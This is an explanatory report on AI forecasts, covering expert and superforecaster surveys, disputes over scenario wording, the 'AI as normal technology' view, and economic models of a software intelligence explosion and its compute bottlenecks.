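# Could AI change far more than most forecasts expect?

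## What most forecasters expect, and what would count as more

AI forecasters estimate how capable artificial intelligence systems will become, and how much they will change the world, by some future date. They draw on surveys of experts, trends in test results and economic models. The systems they consider today are mostly large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very large amounts of text. These models can now write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most forecasters expect AI to matter a great deal. Whether it could matter far more than they expect depends on what they expect and on what counts as more.

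### Terms and measures

"AI progress" can mean gains in capability, which is what an AI system can do when tested, or transformation, which is large change that AI brings about in research, the economy or society. A model that can keep a company's books as well as a bookkeeper is a gain in capability. If bookkeeping departments then closed across a country, that would be transformation, though regulation, habit and software integration might delay it by years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is unavoidably a forecast of both, and that public debate often fails to distinguish them.

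Researchers measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of its problems, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If one model solves 90% of a set of school problems and another solves 30% of a set of research problems, the percentages alone don't show which model is more capable. The ECI accounts for the difficulty of each set, so it can place both models on one scale.

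A second, more concrete measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, rather than the model. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means Mythos succeeded about four times in five at software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

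A forecaster's central forecast is the median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A tail scenario is an outcome far from the median, in either direction, to which they give a small probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert's central forecast is that advanced economies will be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Under the same condition, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance to a tail scenario in which growth is 10% or more.

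### What the surveys find

Surveys of AI researchers go back more than a decade, and their predicted dates for human-level AI have tended to move closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the shift from Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents saw roughly even odds of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. Karger and colleagues report that Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate for AI outperforming humans at all tasks was 2047. Answers to one-off surveys like these depend on the wording of the question and on any numbers respondents see first, and the people who reply may differ from those who do not.

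The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an attempt to do better by questioning the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most questions have criteria, fixed in advance, for judging the answers, and the organisers tie part of the pay to accuracy. For many quantities they collect 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, so that respondents can express uncertainty.

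Experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts on LEAP, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't prove that either group is right. In an earlier tournament, the two groups performed about equally well on near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

LEAP's broadest question is how much AI will transform society. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Each level represents a much larger effect than the one below. In the panel's eighth wave, between April and May 2026, respondents divided 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for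 the top three levels. The bottom row of the table below shows the remaining probability.

| Level | Kind of technology | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Event that defines an epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | Video recorders, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

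The most common expectation is that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did. But the average expert also sees a 35% chance of a larger change, one that most people would call extreme.

These numbers have risen slightly since the first wave in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The probability experts gave to level 9 or above changed less. It was 32% in 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, and only three points higher in 2026. Opinion seems to have converged on "technology of the century" more than it has shifted to higher levels.

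The same wave also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings. Here it meant a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 ability on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the institute's post gives a stricter definition, based on the top human performer, so the dates below are somewhat less exact. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

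The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and even odds only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians taken across many people do not combine exactly, but they are still far more conservative than the predictions of the heads of the leading AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

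Expectations for the economy are even more modest. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year around 2030, which is somewhat above official projections but well within the usual range.

There is a wide spread around all these medians. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's stated uncertainty about their own answer. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth.

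The Forecasting Research Institute's posts on the next two waves contain no new figures for the Richter scale or AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which was about catastrophes and crime. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, was about health, wealth and happiness.

### Three scenarios for 2030, and a disputed number

Both of those waves used three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030 that LEAP's designers had written for the first survey. They cover only AI capabilities. A capability counts only if at least one AI system has it at a computing cost no higher than a 2025 professional's pay for the same time, and is about as reliable as people who do the work for a living.

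| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Automated laboratories make quick but incremental advances | Years of research take months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Nearly all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would take with normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
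| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any American home at human speed | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

In the first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. But the survey respondents had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

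A predicted share of votes is not a probability, as titotal explained in December 2025 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In an example adapted from that post, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to vote "rapid" if it doesn't. This expert should predict an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel predicted a 23% share, that would imply they thought rapid progress was only about 4% likely. The two numbers are certain to match only if the expert trusts the panel to vote unanimously and correctly.

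Probably few respondents did any such arithmetic. The scenario text runs to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and titotal suspects that many people answered the question they expected, which was how likely each scenario was. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing this. If many did, the 23% may be close to a real probability, but nobody can tell how many respondents read the question each way.

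The institute worded the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that a group's verdict deserves more trust than an individual's, and that one question out of eighteen did not greatly affect the report's main findings. The team nevertheless corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Titotal accepted the correction and proposed that future surveys also ask the direct question, alongside ones that can be scored. When Karger and colleagues put the same scenarios to economists, again asking how a future panel would judge, the economists gave the rapid one 14% on average.

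Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the wording, also objected to the slow scenario, arguing in a comment under titotal's post that even this scenario requires a lot of progress and is a poor floor for a survey with no lower option. Bouchard's best evidence is about robots. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users tend to be bullish about AI, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, which is later than the slow scenario puts robots in some kitchens. The objection now looks weaker for software. In May 2026 Mythos could already do three-hour tasks with 80% success, and a model can do longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time, so success at half of all eight-hour jobs no longer looks remote. LEAP respondents were told that progress might be uneven and that they should choose the best overall fit, but anyone who expected very little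 progress would still have had to choose "slow".

At the other end, "rapid" likewise has no upper limit, which matters more for the prospect of extreme change. A panelist who expects AI to match the best human workers in 2030 and then level off gives the same answer as one who expects it to be far beyond them and still accelerating.

### Four ways to exceed the forecast

Faster growth on the same path would mean that AI stays the same kind of technology and improves in the ways it already does, but sooner than expected. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert thought that models would manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If models reached that level well before those dates, it would be a surprise of this kind, and it would show up in time horizons and in the ECI. The view that AI will speed up its own development begins with this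 kind of growth. It relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If the effect is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a LEAP wave on this mechanism. The rival view is that progress will stay fast but won't keep accelerating. Even then, progress could exceed the survey medians if the existing trend is steeper than the panelists assumed.

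Forecasters might also be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about how far. Survey definitions mostly compare AI with humans, using the 90th-percentile professional for AGI, and the prize-winning novelist and the competent chief executive for the rapid scenario. AI might level off near those levels, or it might become as much better than human experts as chess programs now are than grandmasters. People who believe in an intelligence explosion generally have to assume this higher limit as well as fast progress, since accelerating progress would soon reach a limit close to human level and stop.

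A different kind of system might also emerge. When LEAP's organisers asked in 2025 what held AI back, the answers included shallow reasoning, a lack of long-term memory and limited learning after training. Larger and better-trained versions of present models may overcome all these limits. Others think that overcoming some of them requires a different design, for instance one that learns from experience as a new employee does. People who hold this view can be sceptical about today's models and still expect very large change in the end. A trend line fitted to present systems would be a poor guide to when such a design might arrive or what it could do.

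The remaining possibility is that AI systems develop as forecasters expect, but the same abilities have larger effects. Even if the rapid scenario comes true, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected American growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate with precedents in the twentieth century. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work the same paper summarises, give roughly even odds to "explosive" growth by 2100, far above historical rates, if AI becomes able to substitute broadly for human labour. Both forecasts assume very capable machines but differ on how much they would change the economy. People who expect AI to change the world at the pace of earlier technologies can accept steep gains in capability. They mainly deny that the effects will be so large or so quick, and history gives them some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects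 of AI* (2026) reports that some of the economists recalled that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity.

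## The view that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier technologies

Many people who think AI will change the world gradually still expect the change to be large. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. But they expect the change to take decades, with people and organisations staying in control of AI systems throughout. They call this the median outcome and do not give it a probability.

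### From a new method to a changed economy

The argument for this view is that a discovery in a laboratory goes through several steps before it affects society. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People start using the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Different things slow each step, so a breakthrough in one does not automatically speed up the others.

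Invention slows down when researchers concentrate on the same few ideas. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the AI community may be worse than other scientific communities at finding new ideas. Turning an invention into a product then takes longer than test results would lead people to expect, because the product has to be reliable as well as capable. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use law as an example. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions, and a legal tool that sometimes makes things up is risky to use.

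People also need time to learn what a product is good for. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. According to the guide, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

The last step is often the slowest, since it requires many people to change together. This helps explain the long delay with electricity. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that businesses had to redesign their warehouses and workflows before they got the full benefit. Some institutions hardly change at all. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost.

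Most of these obstacles lie outside AI systems, so Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day should not have counted against their view either. Their view is therefore hard to test with evidence about capability alone. One possible test comes from a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, in which a participant recalled Narayanan saying he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents can now finish many long software jobs, but whether they amount to such an assistant is a matter of judgement.

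### Narayanan's chain of distinctions

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's research, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan disagreed in a note on Substack. He argued that people were confusing six different things, and that reaching one does not guarantee reaching the next. He named the six without defining them, so the examples in this table are only illustrations.

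| Stage | What it might look like in an AI company |
|---|---|
| Task delegation | A researcher asks a model to write the code for an experiment, then checks and corrects it |
| Task automation | The model does this well enough that nobody needs to check |
| Process automation | Models choose the experiments, run them, interpret the results and decide what to try next |
| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would have |
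| Recursive self-improvement | The better models carry out the next round of research, and do it better |
| Intelligence explosion | Each round brings larger or quicker gains than the one before |

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would grow enormously and engineers would become obsolete. He writes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

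He and Kapoor explain why in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). Engineers decide what to build, then design and write it, then test it and take responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up the middle part. The paper cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study found that AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

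A rough calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the work on a release, and AI makes that quarter eight times faster. The release then takes 0.75 + 0.25/8, or about 0.78, of the original time, which allows 28% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only a third more. A quarter is a plausible share, since a 2019 review found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. But the calculation assumes that the other three-quarters of the work stays at human speed.

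Narayanan expects something similar in AI research. He takes Level 5 on Anthropic's chart, which is still at zero, to mean full autonomy on individual tasks. He predicts that even this would not cause a sudden break, because AI would do whatever people understand well enough to specify, and people would do the "interstitial" work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. One of his examples is radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists. The profession is still growing, even though Narayanan knows of no particular capability at which radiologists beat AI.

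He also thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because they can oversee the process at the points where it still depends on them. A closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, would remove those points. He would rather governments regulate such loops than limit computing power.

Narayanan argues that even recursive self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans), because the remaining bottlenecks are outside the system. For example, an AI cannot redesign itself to make a regulator decide sooner. This argument is more convincing about AI's effects on the world than about how capable AI becomes.

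### More research without more progress

Narayanan draws on the history of science to question the link between automation and faster progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), he and Kapoor point out that the number of papers scientists published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. One of their measures is the age of the discoveries that win Nobel prizes. In 1970, 90% of the winning discoveries had been published within the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50% had. Either breakthroughs have become rarer or people take longer to recognise them.

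Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the overproduction of papers is one cause of slow scientific progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when the number grows they concentrate on work that is already famous and miss new ideas. Universities count publications when they hire, which encourages researchers to choose safe projects. If this is right, using AI to produce more papers would not speed up progress.

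*What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) reports that many economists prefer another explanation for the slowdown, which is that discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates. In that case, extra research by AI would still help, though each unit of effort would achieve less, whereas it could do harm if the problem is overproduction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that harder discoveries explain at most part of the slowdown, since new fields keep opening up with easy questions. They also admit that every measure of progress has flaws. One popular measure, based on citations, does not count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a disruptive advance.

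Newer studies give the paradox some support. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research by James Evans and co-authors, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and are promoted sooner, but that their work covers a narrower set of questions. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

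AI companies differ from science as a whole because their researchers are under less pressure to publish and can often measure fairly quickly whether a change has improved a model. Narayanan himself thinks it is too early to tell whether the paradox will affect companies that hand much of their research to AI. He worries that they will see productivity rise at once but recognise real progress only in retrospect, and so pursue the wrong thing. Using the same or similar models could also lead their researchers towards the same ideas.

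### Assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, argue that the more confident predictions of transformation depend on beliefs about how history works, which technical knowledge about current AI cannot settle. People disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating.

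Predictions of accelerating technological change are older than modern AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a point of runaway change, was inevitable, but said nobody could yet predict how it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that each technology eventually levels off but a steeper one replaces it, so overall growth stays exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, and called such an outcome likely only if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the science fiction of the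 1990s.

Where an idea came from does not show whether it is true. Adams's mistake is a good reason to distrust laws of history, but forecasters today can also use test results and measurements from inside AI companies, which neither Adams nor Vinge had. The gradual view also relies on an assumption about history, that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a non sequitur because the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with past technologies. Narayanan partly allows for this in his keynote, where he says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

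### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams gives a useful way to sort these disagreements in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). The people in his title believe that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each belief combines a claim about the direction of AI development with claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone might agree, for example, that AI will do more and more AI research, but doubt that this will compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

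Williams leans towards the sceptics because he thinks people should start out doubting an event as extraordinary as the largest and fastest transformation in human history. But he finds no sceptical argument decisive, and he thinks the best ones count only against claims about the speed and scale of change. He accepts the claims about its direction, partly because AI capabilities have kept growing faster than many critics expected. He also cites a METR assessment that bears directly on Narayanan's chain. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. If METR is right, automation has already sped up progress somewhat, at least on benchmarks, though well short of an intelligence explosion.

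Narayanan and Kapoor are less willing to compromise with the opposing view. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they warn that combining their view with its rival may be inconsistent. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". A forecaster who mostly agrees with them should therefore keep a separate, low-probability scenario for very fast change, because raising the central forecast slightly would not represent that risk.

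### If AI could do the unspecified work too

Some reasons to expect people to keep the unspecified work depend on what AI can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that today's AI is so unreliable that a team shipping important code without understanding it would endanger its survival. This fits poorly with their claim that AI's lack of capability is not what protects the work of deciding and delivering. More reliable AI would weaken the argument, and AI that did unspecified work as well as people do would remove it. In the software calculation, making the whole job eight times faster would allow eight times as many releases, whereas speeding up only the coding allowed 28% more.

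Borretti argues in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* that technology has already automated most of what people can formalise, so AI that could do the rest would take automation to 100% in one jump. New kinds of work might not help displaced workers. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer that AI would learn new jobs more efficiently than people could, leaving those workers with "nothing to switch to".

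People may also slow AI's effects by limiting what they allow it to do. In an interview that Kling (2026) excerpted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan says that people are very unlikely to leave unspecified work to AI because of "unknown unknowns". He and Kapoor also argue that societies can keep humans accountable through law and shared norms even after the technical barriers are gone. These limits could survive any gain in capability, but people would have to keep choosing them, and a company that has humans approve every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly supervised agents make the news because they are rare. Their argument that humans will stay in control is mostly a prescription, and they describe their view as a whole as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

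### Does slow adoption slow research inside AI companies?

Narayanan argues in his slides that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier technologies. He says AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it first. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads and could gather it only as fast as safety allowed.

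How much this matters depends on where the feedback comes from. In driving, medicine or management, developers often can't tell how well an AI system works until someone tries it in practice. In programming and mathematics, though, a computer can check much of the work. Williams mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic found the proof in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, without anyone having to reorganise an industry first, and others have since verified it.

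AI research is more like programming than medicine in how easily it can adopt AI. Much of it is writing code and running experiments on the company's own computers, and the people who build the tools also use them. Narayanan and Kapoor chose software engineering as their test case partly because it has very few regulatory barriers, and research inside an AI company also has very few. The slow changes in law and organisation that hold back AI elsewhere would therefore have little effect there. Limits on invention would remain, such as scarce computing power, the time that experiments take, and diminishing returns to research. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

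An AI company could therefore speed up its own research while hospitals and law firms changed slowly. But it would lack much of the experience from those workplaces that its models might need to become good at medicine and law.

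## The view that AI will speed up its own development

People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI companies could use their own models to make years of progress in months, even while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

### Good's argument and its successors

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. According to the website Boys Who Cried AI, he thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

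Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, though the missed date does not refute his argument. Even if a machine were better than people at designing machines, each improvement could be harder than the last. If the difficulty rose faster than the machine's ability, progress would slow down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows two terms for the possible outcomes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR. Progress accelerates in a "foom", where a 10% improvement in AI software raises the output of AI-produced research by more than 10%, and slows in a "fizzle", where the same improvement raises that output by less than 10%.

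Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, did much of the recent work on which outcome is more likely. Davidson also co-wrote the fullest recent statement of the case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, and that AI could have the opposite effect. Once a model can do research as well as an expert, at about the running cost of today's models, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

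### A model of software progress

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each chip through better algorithms, data and code. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers of the same quality. Let R be research input, the total effort that goes into improving A. Most models of an intelligence explosion use some version of an equation that economists apply to technology in general, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

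growth rate of A = k × R^λ ÷ A^β

The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger β slows growth more as A rises. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or having to wait for each other. If λ is 1, doubling the research input makes progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

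The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β and are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. In the long run, A then grows r times as fast as R, so researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If research input doubled every twelve months and software efficiency every eight, r would be 1.5.

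Once AI does all the research, R depends on A instead of on hiring. Suppose research needs only labour, λ is 1 and r is 1.5. When software efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r), or about 1.6, times as much research as the last one, because the easier ideas are gone. Twice as many researchers can do this in about 80% of the time the last one took, so progress accelerates.

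If r is 0.75, the next doubling needs about 2.5 times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers then take about 1.26 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time. This table shows how long each doubling would take if the first took six months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
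|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7th | 6 weeks | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10th | 3 weeks | 6 months | 4 years |
| All ten together | 2.2 years | 5 years | 17.5 years |

With r at 1.5, the equation would produce infinitely many doublings in about 29 months. That is impossible, so r must fall or some other limit must take effect first. The model can show whether progress would accelerate, but not where the acceleration would end. Duplicated work weakens the acceleration but doesn't reverse it. If λ were 0.5 and r still 1.5, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.79 times.

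In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of an explosion. In one of their example scenarios, AI researchers end up thinking 120 times as fast as people, and each surpasses the top human expert by about three times the gap in ability between that expert and a median one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

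### Estimates of r

The most useful published estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central figures for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about these figures. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that the debate relies on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments would be the best way to settle it. Companies hired more researchers and bought more chips over the same years, so an estimate of r from historical data would be too high if it credited all the progress to the researchers. And r may fall as the best ideas run out.

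Where r lies in the range also matters. In the simple model above, with λ at 1, an r of 1.9 would make progress ten times as fast after about seven doublings of software efficiency. An r of 1.2 would require about 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much on the same chips. An r slightly above 1 could therefore mean a long, mild acceleration that reaches some other limit before it looks like an explosion.

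### When experiments need computing power

The calculation so far assumes that research needs only labour, but researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power (compute). The Cobb-Douglas formula is a common way to include compute. If labour and compute matter equally, research input is the square root of their product. With compute fixed, twice as many AI researchers then produce only 1.41 times as much research. At an r of 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency needs 1.6 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 12% longer, whereas the same r made progress accelerate when research needed only labour.

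If labour's share of research is γ, r must exceed 1/γ. With equal shares for labour and compute, the threshold is 2, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below it if they measure the returns to both inputs together. If labour's share is two-thirds, the threshold drops to 1.5, which is near the middle of their range.

The Cobb-Douglas formula may still be too generous, because it lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the objection with a more flexible formula:

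research = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is labour, α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits research output however much labour is added. With equal weights, unlimited labour could only double output if ρ is −1, but could multiply it by 32 if ρ is −0.2. Compute would be a bottleneck in both cases, but would rule out a large speed-up only in the first.

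In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first empirical estimate of how easily labour can replace compute in frontier AI research, and their two models gave opposite results. In the main model, labour can easily replace compute, so limited compute would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. But if experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, as their alternative model assumes, labour can hardly replace compute.

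The disagreement is partly about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might find ways to extrapolate more. Other discoveries may work only at full scale. Published data are not yet enough to resolve this question, and the answer could matter more than the exact value of r.

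### Why a one-off speed-up is not an explosion

Suppose a company gives its researchers a tool that doubles their output but never improves. At first software efficiency grows twice as fast, but the company also uses up ideas faster, so growth falls back towards its old rate. The company keeps a lead of r doublings in software efficiency. If r is 1.5 and efficiency used to double every year, the company ends up about 18 months ahead of where it would have been without the tool.

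An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI to raise research output by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain, many times in a row. A measured speed-up, however large, does not prove that this will happen. Better evidence would be a speed-up that keeps growing as models improve, without a matching increase in staff or compute. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is among the sceptics of such an explosion.

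### Cotra's arithmetic

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not take part in METR's investigation, worked out how much faster the company's researchers must be working to produce that speedup.

Cotra treats capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the doublings from each add together. Suppose each used to add one doubling a year. To reach four doublings a year while compute still adds one, algorithms would have to add three, or improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they had supplied only a third, four times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve about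 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but carries forward a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

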